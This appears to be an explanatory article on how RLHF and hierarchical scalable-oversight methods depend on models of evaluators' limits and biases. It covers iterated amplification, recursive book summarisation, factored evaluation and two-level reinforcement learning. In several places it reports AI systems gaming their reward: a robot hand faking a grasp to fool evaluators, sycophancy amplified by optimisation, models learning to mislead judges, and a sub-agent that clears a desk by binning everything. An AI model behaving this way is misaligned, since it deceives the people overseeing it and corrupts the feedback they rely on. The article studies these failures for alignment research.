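# Hierarchical human feedback for training AI systems, and the models of human limits it relies on

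## How AI systems learn from human judgements, and which human limits matter

Developers train chatbots and many other AI systems partly on human judgements. People compare a system's outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and developers then adjust the system to produce more outputs like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the work gets longer and requires more expertise. Hierarchical human feedback is a family of methods for addressing this difficulty. Developers split the work into parts small enough to judge, train the system in levels that people can judge separately, or give people AI assistants to help them judge.

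Each of these methods needs a human model, an assumed rule that links what people value to the feedback they give. This rule is often implicit in the formula that turns people's choices into a training signal. A method can fail just because the rule doesn't hold for the people giving the feedback.

### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which developers repeat over several rounds. They usually start with a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text.

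In the first step, the model answers the same prompt twice and a person, the evaluator, picks the better answer. This choice is called a comparison. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the evaluator picks the less wrong one. Some developers let evaluators mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but even then the training often uses only which answer they preferred.

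Comparisons are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000), and the next stage of training needs scores for far more outputs than evaluators could read. So in the second step developers train another model, the reward model, to predict what evaluators would choose. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number as the score.

The third step trains the system itself, which researchers call the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to write next. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Evaluators don't read any outputs in this step. If they made a mistake in the first step, the policy now trains on scores that reproduce it, and nobody can catch the mistake until the next round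 of comparisons, when evaluators may miss it again.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records a winner and no margin. To get numbers out of it, developers assume a link between how good two outputs are and how often an evaluator picks each. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, then

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (q_A - q_B)}}$$

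Here β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better output. With a quality gap of 1 and β = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), so the evaluator picks the better output about 73% of the time. With the same gap, this rises to about 95% at β = 3, while at β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random.

A gap of 3 at β = 1 also gives 95%. Comparisons alone therefore can't distinguish a careful evaluator comparing similar outputs from a sloppy one comparing very different outputs. Lambert's form omits β, which amounts to fixing it at 1 and letting the scale of the scores absorb its effect.

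Preference learning runs the formula backwards. If A wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the gap that best explains the result is ln(73/27), or about 1. If A wins 90, it is about 2.2. Most pairs of outputs get only a comparison or two, so the reward model has to pick up patterns across many different pairs. Developers train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the quantity

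$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

summed over all comparisons, where r is the reward model's score. Scoring the chosen output 1 higher than the rejected one costs 0.31; scoring it 1 lower costs 1.31. Only differences count. Add 100 to every score and nothing changes.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the same project as Lambert's text, traces the single score back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences fit on one scale if they obey a few axioms. Real preferences break nearly all of these axioms. People's preferences change while they are still judging and depend on framing. On complex material, they can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

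There is a more specific trouble, and it matters more for what follows. In the Bradley–Terry model the only way to be bad at judging is to have a low β. An evaluator with a low β makes many mistakes, above all on close calls, but still picks the better output at least half the time. The model has no room for someone who reliably prefers the worse one. (Researchers have proposed replacements for a single fixed β, and some of them do make room.)

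### Four kinds of cognitive limit

People sometimes reliably prefer the worse output, usually for an identifiable reason. A cognitive limit is a bound on what an evaluator can read, know, pay attention to or reason through, or a consistent bias in how they do it.

The most obvious limit is how much a person can read in the time available. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and gave them three minutes per question. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. Reading the whole passage in that time would have required a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute. Even before the researchers applied RLHF to the model, the evaluators misjudged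 41 to 43% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers offered a bonus for correct judgements, so lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the errors.

Evaluators may also lack the knowledge a judgement requires, and extra time does not reliably fix this. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of evaluators who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors.

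An evaluator may also see only part of what the system did. In the standard example, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object in three dimensions, while evaluators saw flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not tell this from a real grasp, so they rewarded it.

The remaining limit is bias, which can affect evaluators even when they have the time, the knowledge and the full view. Lambert says that evaluators give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and he also lists biases involving length, formatting habits and agreement with what the user already believes. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add effects that psychologists have studied for decades, such as anchoring, where someone's estimate shifts towards a number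 they have just seen. They also note that hardly anyone has applied this research to people judging free-form text. It seems safe to assume that such biases get into training data, but how large they are there is mostly unknown.

These limits overlap. Casper and colleagues observe that an evaluator who has access to everything but no time to read it has, in effect, a partial view. The limits are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one can fail to address the others. For example, splitting a program into short functions helps an evaluator who is short of time but not one who can't read code.

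### Random and systematic error

Random errors average out over repeated or independent judgements. Systematic errors recur in the same direction, so more judgements do not remove them.

The evaluator described earlier picks the better of two outputs 73% of the time. If nine such evaluators judge independently and vote, the majority is right about 93% of the time. But if all nine overrate a confident tone, as if it added 1.5 to an output's quality, voting can make the result worse. When a plainly written output is better than a confident one by 1, the evaluators perceive the confident one as better by 0.5. Each evaluator then picks the better output only 38% of the time, and a majority of the nine picks it only about 22% of the time. A reward model fitted to a million such comparisons would learn, very precisely, to add 1.5 for a confident tone.

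Reward models tolerate random error well. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites work suggesting that more than 25% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a popular public dataset, are noise. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of its training labels with random ones, its reward model still scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark where guessing gives 0.5, which the paper judged competitive with clean data. The model scored 0.722 with three quarters of the labels random, and fell to about chance only when every label was random.

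Temporary conditions, as well as lasting beliefs, can cause systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift what evaluators reward. They propose a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data. Whatever causes the shifts, they would average out if they were independent and centred on the evaluators' settled preferences. A persistent shift in one direction would not average out and would enter the reward model, even if no evaluator influenced any other.

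So far this concerns only what the reward model learns. Training the policy makes things worse, for a reason that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly. In the idealised version of the third step, the trained policy writes an output y with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is how often the starting model would have written it, r(y) is its reward, and k measures how hard the developers optimise. Return to the two outputs, and suppose the starting model writes them equally often. The confident one has a reward 0.5 higher. At k = 1 the policy writes it 62% of the time, just as often as evaluators chose it. At k = 10 the odds are $e^5$ to 1, or 148 to 1. What was a mild lean among the evaluators has become nearly the only thing the policy does.

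Optimisation favours outputs that get an undeserved bonus because they score higher, which requires no knowledge of the bias or intent to exploit it. Random error doesn't favour any particular kind of output in the long run. With a finite number of comparisons, some of it remains in the reward model as quirks that a policy can also exploit. Developers can reduce these quirks by buying more comparisons, but more comparisons of the same sort don't reduce a shared bias.

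Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, generated 64 responses that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the error scored higher on average. They then optimised by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one that scored highest. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Optimisation therefore also strengthens good judgement where the evaluators had it.

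Something similar happened in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. The episode fits the mechanism well, but the diagnosis is the company's own, and it concerns clicks from ordinary users, who differ from paid evaluators in many ways.

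The best-known laboratory evidence is shakier. Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made their model more convincing without making it more correct: in one setting the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that some 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passage at all. A policy in that position can't learn to be right, so it may as well learn to be persuasive. When they repaired one of the setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the part with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How strongly ordinary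 RLHF acts on that incentive is a question the original experiment can't settle. (The 41 to 43% error rates from before RLHF don't depend on the faulty training.)

### Why this is pressing in 2026

When a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics, developers can avoid the limits of human judgement by rewarding correctness directly. Everything else depends on human judgement, including advice, essays, research plans, and whether working code does what its user actually needed.

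In these remaining areas, AI systems are overtaking the people who evaluate them. UK AISI treats it as normal for the model to know more about the task than its human judges, and lists human limits that may affect the training signal: limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and idiosyncratic prior beliefs. All of these can produce systematic error. Voudouris and colleagues point to systems that already exceed human performance in competition mathematics and coding. In a 2024 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argued that AI systems can do increasingly difficult tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. He argued that RLHF should start to fail around the point where the tasks systems can do become too difficult for people to evaluate reliably.

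Human limits matter even more if developers hand safety research to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of this research has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Agents under optimisation pressure would then tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, even without intending to deceive.

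Scalable oversight refers to methods for giving correct feedback on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. UK AISI describes the basic idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones where human judgement is reliable.

Yan and Lipton's *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a system that must write a 2,000-word argumentative essay, made up of ten 200-word arguments, for an evaluator who judges reliably only up to 200 words. An ordinary comparison of two essays would involve 4,000 words, twenty times the evaluator's limit. If the evaluator judges each essay by its first 200 words, the limit causes a systematic error, because the policy will learn to write excellent openings while the other nine arguments hardly affect its reward. The evaluator can, however, reliably judge each argument on its own, as well as a list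 of the ten.

Hierarchical feedback can make use of this in three ways. A hierarchy of tasks splits the question of whether the essay is good into smaller and smaller questions until the evaluator can answer each one, then combines the answers. A hierarchy of levels within the trained system splits the writing between a high-level policy that chooses the arguments and a low-level policy that writes each one out, so evaluators can judge the two separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) singled out this approach as particularly promising for oversight. With a hierarchy of evaluators, the essay stays whole, and AI systems that people have already trained help them judge the more capable system that wrote it.

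## Splitting a task into parts that a person can judge

Decomposition means splitting a task, or a judgement about a task, into smaller ones and then combining the answers. It rests on the assumption that someone who has judged the parts separately can tell from them whether the whole is good. Researchers have tried decomposition on toy algorithms, novels, chatbot answers and plans for websites, and the assumption has held better in some cases than in others.

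### Iterated amplification

Several later designs build on iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as designing a city's transit system. The method needs a person and a model that answers questions. At first the model answers at random. Training then repeats a cycle:

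1. The person takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly, from the original question alone.

A person working with several copies of the model should do a little better than one copy alone, and step 4 moves that improvement into the model. In the next cycle, the person can use the better copies to take on slightly harder questions. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this second model produces the training data.

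One of their test problems shows how the cycle builds up to harder questions. A rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to say where an item ends up after, for example, 12 shuffles. The question splits into two: where is the item after 6 shuffles, and where does an item in that position go after 6 more? Early in training, the model correctly answers only questions about 2 or 3 shuffles, because looking up single shuffles is enough to answer them. Once it has learned those, it can learn to answer questions about 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. No training example involves more than one layer of splitting. If a person split every question into five parts, six layers would correspond to a tree of 15,625 leaf questions, but nobody would have to work through the tree.

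Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to improve on its neural network's first guess, and the network then trains on the result of the search. But the rules of a game determine who won, while iterated amplification has no standard for a good answer beyond the way the person splits questions and combines answers. If the person combines them badly, the model learns to do the same.

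The experiments covered five algorithmic problems, including the shuffles, shortest paths through a network and long chains of variable assignments. Models trained with iterated amplification learned them almost as fast as models trained in the ordinary way on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

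The experiments did not involve human judges. A hand-written program did all the splitting, and it immediately received the correct answer to every leaf question, such as where one shuffle sends an item. The results therefore show that the training cycle is stable when the splits are right and the leaf answers contain no errors. The experiments did not test any of the cognitive limits that make decomposition necessary, and Christiano and colleagues say that they provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

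The paper relies on argument to support the claim that copies of a model do better together than one copy alone. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because ten copies that together do only 10% better than one still provide something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the task needn't divide into parallel jobs. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite careers and rivalries, which the copies don't have. These points make it plausible that collaboration helps. They are less convincing on whether the help is always real, because the person also judges what counts as better, and an answer that merely looks 10% better to them would train the model just as effectively.

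*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) kept the core of the method, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has access to that model. It added a safeguard in which the person periodically inspects the model during training, with the model's help.

### Summarising novels in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) introduced real evaluators and real texts to this line of work. The OpenAI team used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. The books they trained on, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words, so neither the model nor an evaluator with only a few minutes could read a whole book.

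A fixed program cut a typical book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. It repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually three layers above the passages. The model also received as many of its earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit, so that it could follow the story.

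Evaluators gave feedback on single steps in this tree, either by writing a summary for the model to imitate or by comparing two that the model had written. The comparisons trained a reward model. Evaluators judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. Above the bottom layer, that text was a string of machine-written summaries, which evaluators did not check against the book. The reward for a book's final summary was not passed back to the passage summaries underneath it.

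Splitting the task saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took an evaluator over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more, so the full job took more than 50 times as long as a single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time evaluators needed for 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

To test the model, the researchers had two evaluators read each of 40 popular books that were published in 2020 and weren't in the model's training data. The evaluators wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the best model's summaries, more than 15% got a 5 and more than 5% got a 6. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse.

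People also rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the model's work at any single step. A summary that satisfied someone comparing it with its input could still disappoint someone who had read the book.

Splitting the text sometimes removed context the model needed. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, which the chapter makes clear means a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. An evaluator who saw only the passage might well have approved that summary. The most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions, and the researchers suspect that joining summaries together made this worse.

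Other losses are harder to blame on any one step. Wu and colleagues describe a resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Every summary in the tree can be good by its own standard while the book's main theme is lost. A clue in a mystery novel can be lost the same way, because its importance only becomes clear 200 pages later. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

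More feedback at the upper layers didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first small portion of each tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and a later version trained on the full tree got worse for reasons the researchers could not establish. The summaries that evaluators worked from may have contributed. Evaluators agreed with each other less when these summaries were less coherent, so their feedback became less reliable towards the top of the tree, where errors from lower layers had also accumulated.

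The type of book also seems to have mattered. Only six of the 40 were non-fiction, but they received five of the seven highest average ratings. Perhaps chapters of non-fiction are easier to understand on their own than chapters of a novel, though Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence.

Models have become able to read whole books since both papers were published, so the case for decomposition now rests mostly on making the output easier for people to judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens in 2024, enough for several novels at once, and a model like that can connect an early clue to the ending without relying on summaries of the chapters between. But an evaluator still needs 12 hours to read a novel. A summary written in one pass also lacks the intermediate summaries that, in the older design, let a person trace a stated fact back to its passage.

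### Splitting the judgement instead of the work

Ought, a research organisation that studied decomposition with human participants, had already made this distinction in *What we do and why* (2019), which calls splitting up the work "factored generation" and splitting up the assessment "factored evaluation". Factored generation produces examples of good work for a model to imitate, but training a model that can't imitate them exactly also requires judging which of its imperfect attempts are better. Factored evaluation provides these judgments, so it can serve as a reward.

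A recent example is *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an interface for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 breaks both answers into short claims, each with a single piece of information. For example, one sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes four claims. The interface fades the claims less relevant to the user's question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. The original texts stay available.

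In the main study, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display. The pairs came from the public HH-RLHF dataset, and the researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the dataset's recorded preference. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out the participants who were most certain of their answers. Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

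A majority vote of three people who are each right 61.6% of the time would be right about 67% of the time, if their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair. The interface therefore gives roughly the benefit of two extra evaluators for 18 seconds of an evaluator's time. The result is narrow, though, because the study used only ten pairs of answers and the researchers had removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge. The study also measured accuracy against HH-RLHF's comparisons, which appear too noisy to be a reliable standard.

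A follow-up with 36 people tested which features mattered. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the fading. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions from a group of that size.

The researchers also ran a simulation, in which a language model scored the answers and a Bradley–Terry rule with an adjustable β turned the scores into choices. Splitting the answers into claims helped at every setting below β = 2, which they read as a sign that decomposition is most useful to unreliable evaluators. There may be a simpler explanation. They describe the scores of the claims as averaged, but the formula they print adds them up. If one answer has ten claims and each is better by 0.05, adding gives a gap of 0.5 where averaging gives 0.05, and a wider gap has the same effect as a higher β. Some of the simulated benefit could be arithmetic.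 (The experiments with people don't have this problem.)

Shi, Cheng and colleagues say that DxHF suits factual comparisons but not judgements of coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that an evaluator might never read the whole text, and that analysing the pieces alone can mislead.

Another design splits the task before there is any finished work to judge. Someone who asks an AI system for a recipe-sharing website may be unable to specify what the site needs or to check the code afterwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the request into a tree of small decisions. An AI agent goes through the tree branch by branch and asks the user to pick or rank options. The user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. After each branch, the agent summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree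 to fit them. At the end, a model writes a requirements document from the user's choices.

The main test used 37 websites. For each one, the researchers prepared a detailed target document and had another language model play a non-expert user who wanted exactly that site. The score was the share of the target's requirements that the finished document met. The researchers compared the tree with free-form chat and with coding tools that asked no questions.

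| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form chat | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure is the tree's 54% improvement over free-form chat, both using Gemini. That baseline is weak, because chatting with Gemini produced a worse document than asking the user nothing. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved the score by 19% with Gemini, 39% with GPT-5 and under 4% with Claude.

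The evidence from real people is limited. The simulated users agreed with human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% agreement among the annotators, but only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases. That person's documents came closer to the target as the questions went on, but Zhou and colleagues report no comparison between these documents and those from another method.

Training the agent that asks the questions with a reward that only penalised "don't care" replies raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, but the score fell on two of the three parts of the document that the training had left out. Adding an evaluation of the document against its target raised the average to 0.559. So the user's reactions to small questions give some information about the whole document, but much less than an evaluation of the whole adds.

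Small decisions also make it easy to accept the system's suggestions. In one published exchange with the real user, the agent asked three questions about a website-monitoring tool and marked a recommended option for each. The user answered two of them with "recommended". Zhou and colleagues warn that the tree could amplify an early misunderstanding, because every later question builds on the preferences gathered so far.

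A larger study suggests this sort of deference is a general risk. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. In one condition, Gemini split each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. With this help, the majority answer of three people was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people working unaided. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when answering alone, the help lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%.

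On one of the eight datasets, which tests cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The researchers caution that the comparison is observational and doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop. Even so, an overall gain of two points can occur alongside a large loss in the cases where a human check would have been useful. Splitting a task into smaller parts helps only if people actually judge each part.

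### When good parts make a bad whole

Even if evaluators judge every part carefully, their verdicts may not combine into a correct verdict on the whole. Ought spent several years studying this question under the name factored cognition, asking whether people can solve a hard problem together when each of them sees only a small piece.

Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Most of the sessions were spent splitting up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not count them as evidence for or against the method. By 2019 it had moved on to experiments in which a poorly informed judge supervised experts who knew more and had more time.

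The clearest test was an experiment by Ought (2020) on arguments about 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. Each argument was a small tree, with a main claim at the top and layers of supporting claims and evidence underneath. A participant judging a step saw only that step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence offered for it. At least four people judged each step.

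Ought then combined the estimates using a rule with adjustable strictness. For example, it could take the 25th percentile, so that estimates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% would count as 17.5%, which gives the sceptics more weight than an average would. A step passed if the result was above a threshold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. This suited Ought's priority of avoiding accepting bad arguments, even if that meant rejecting some good ones.

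The procedure caught some of the bad arguments, because arguments for false claims often contained a step that looked implausible on its own. This is encouraging for cases where the fault lies inside a single part, but the procedure helps less when an argument misleads by leaving something out. For example, an argument that a critic liked a film might accurately quote the critic's praise for the photography and the lead actor. Each step looks reasonable, but the review might go on to say that the film wastes both, and only someone who has seen the rest of it would know.

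Faults can also lie between parts, as the 2,000-word essay from the previous section can show. Say it argues that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Its third argument is that the charge will clear the roads, because many drivers will switch to the bus. Its seventh is that the charge will pay for new tram lines, because nearly all drivers will keep coming and pay it. Both are well written and cite respectable evidence, and an evaluator who reads them separately approves of both. The list of ten arguments doesn't reveal the problem either, since clearing the roads and paying for trams sound perfectly compatible. The contradiction is in the assumptions. (Strictly speaking, at least one of the arguments must rest on a false premise, but nothing inside either one points to it.)

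Suppose an evaluator scores each of an essay's ten arguments out of 10, and the training signal is the sum. An inconsistent essay whose arguments each deserve 8 gets 80, while a consistent essay whose arguments each deserve 7 gets only 70. Scoring each argument more carefully would not change this, because the sum doesn't measure how well the arguments fit together.

Checking the arguments in pairs would catch this contradiction. Ten arguments make 45 pairs, which is tedious but possible. But each pair is 400 words, twice what this evaluator can judge reliably. Cutting every argument to 100 words would bring the pairs within the limit, but might remove the assumption that matters, as happened to the clues and resentments in the novels. Some contradictions also appear only when three arguments are compared, and ten arguments make 120 groups of three.

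A well-chosen leaf question works much better. A person can quickly answer "What share of drivers does this argument assume will stop coming?" for each argument, and the answers immediately show the conflict. The difficulty is knowing to ask it. Iterated amplification has an advantage here over the fixed tree of summaries, because the person chooses each subquestion after reading the earlier answers and can follow up a suspicion. The book-summarising program could not do this because it divided the text by length.

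Training would probably make such contradictions more common than they are in the starting model's essays. The argument about traffic scores best if it assumes that many drivers give up, while the argument about trams scores best if it assumes that few do. Rewarding each argument separately therefore pushes the policy towards whichever assumption suits that argument, which produces a systematic error.

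Developers can reduce the problem by giving evaluators more context, as DxHF does by keeping the full answers on the screen. Wu and colleagues considered a similar approach for summarizing books, in which evaluators would have judged each summary against the original text and used the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They liked the idea but put it off, partly because it would have made the evaluators' job harder and partly because their models could not take in enough text, a limitation that has since largely disappeared.

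People have to judge some finished work as a whole to find out how much they missed by judging only the parts. For the 40 test books, that took 80 complete readings, or about 960 hours at 12 hours each. When nobody can judge the whole, developers can't run this check, and they can't guarantee anything about the finished work without assuming something about how its parts combine.

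## Training a two-level system when people can judge only short outputs

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a system in levels, with an upper level that breaks the task into subtasks and a lower level that carries them out. Some researchers have spelled out the assumptions this requires about the parts.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a hierarchical approach to oversight in which a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions, each covering a long stretch of work, and hands each one to a sub-agent. The top-level agent rewards the sub-agents for doing what it asked, and they can delegate in turn. A person needs to reward only the top-level agent, which makes so few decisions that it may be able to learn from very sparse feedback. The sub-agents get frequent feedback from the agent above them, which takes none of the person's time.

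The same paper notes in a footnote that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the person's. Suppose a robot is cleaning an office, and its top-level agent rewards a sub-agent for clearing a desk. The sub-agent could earn the reward by sweeping everything into the bin. The person would find out only by inspecting the office, and even then might not notice that a letter was missing.

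Yan and Lipton have people judge the lowest level of the hierarchy instead of the highest. In the simplest version of their model, evaluators judge only that level, because its work comes in pieces short enough for them to judge.

### Two short outputs in place of a long one

In the model, a high-level policy makes $H_h$ choices, and a low-level policy takes $H_l$ steps after each one, so the whole output has $H_h \times H_l$ steps. Evaluators give reliable feedback only on outputs of up to $\max(H_h, H_l)$ steps. For the essay of ten 200-word arguments, $H_h$ is 10 and $H_l$ is 200, so the limit is 200 words.

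A two-level system could in principle cover the square of the number of words an evaluator can judge. With a limit of 200 words, that is 40,000 words, but only if the text divides into 200 arguments of 200 words each.

Each high-level choice sets a goal, a state that the low-level policy should reach by the end of its turn. In the essay, the state is everything written so far. If the choice is the instruction "add an argument that the charge will clear the roads", the goal is the same essay with that argument included. The low-level policy also earns points as it writes for good wording and clear structure. The quality of the whole essay is the sum of these points.

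Training both levels together is difficult because the high-level policy has to learn what its choices lead to, and that depends on the low-level policy, which is still learning. The system may write an argument badly early in training but write it well later, so the high-level policy's early experience goes out of date.

### When evaluators give ratings

Yan and Lipton's first algorithm uses numerical ratings. For each argument in an essay, it works like this:

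1. The high-level policy picks the argument that looks most promising, counting both its own value and that of the arguments that could follow it. The estimates are deliberately optimistic about arguments the system has seldom tried, so that it tries them.
2. The low-level policy writes the argument.
3. An evaluator rates the 200 words.
4. The low-level policy trains on these ratings, and their total becomes the high-level policy's reward for having picked that argument.

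Nobody rates the list of arguments or the finished essay.

The low-level policy also gets a large bonus, κ, if it ends at its goal. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem this kind of bonus prevents. Suppose a subtask can end in two ways, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.99. A low-level policy that always ends in the second way scores within 1% of the best possible, so it seems to have almost finished learning, but it never reaches the goal the high-level policy set. In the essay, this could be a well-written paragraph that argues for the wrong point, so the next argument has nothing to build on.

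Yan and Lipton set κ to at least $2 H_h H_l$, which is 4,000 for the essay. Each word earns between 0 and 1 points, so an argument can earn at most 200 and the whole essay at most 2,000. A low-level policy that misses its goal more than 5% of the time therefore can't outscore one that always reaches it, however well it writes. The factor of 2 is there because, in the proof, a miss can reduce the score by up to 2,000 points in the rest of the essay and by up to 2,000 more through errors in the high-level policy's estimates.

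The bonus also stabilises the upper level. The algorithm treats every choice as leading to its goal from the start, and the bonus trains the low-level policies until this is nearly true. This avoids having to estimate where each choice leads, since those estimates would keep changing.

With this in place, Yan and Lipton can bound the system's regret, meaning its total shortfall from the best policy over the course of training. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

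$$\text{total regret} \lesssim \sum_{\text{subtasks}} \left( R + H_h H_l \sqrt{N} \right)$$

where R is a bound on the regret within a subtask, including the penalty for missed goals, and N is how often the system has practised that subtask. The important feature is the sum. If every argument reaches its goal and earns 90% of what it could, the essay also earns 90%. If the losses multiplied, ten such arguments would leave it with 35%. With a standard learning algorithm at the lower level, the average regret per essay shrinks with the square root of the number of essays, so 100 times as many essays cut it tenfold.

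Ratings of the parts are enough here because they all use the same scale. If the argument about roads gets 150 and the argument about trams gets 120, the ratings show both how good each paragraph is and which argument was more worth making. This is demanding for evaluators, who have to mean the same thing by 150 for every topic.

### Why comparing drafts isn't enough

Comparisons don't require a shared scale, but they carry less information. Suppose evaluators compare two drafts of the argument about roads, with qualities of 5 and 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, they pick the better draft 73% of the time. The percentage is the same for two drafts of the argument about trams with qualities of 2 and 1, and it would be the same if their qualities were 9 and 8. The comparisons train the low-level policy to write each argument well, but they don't show whether the tram argument is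 the weakest in the essay or the strongest.

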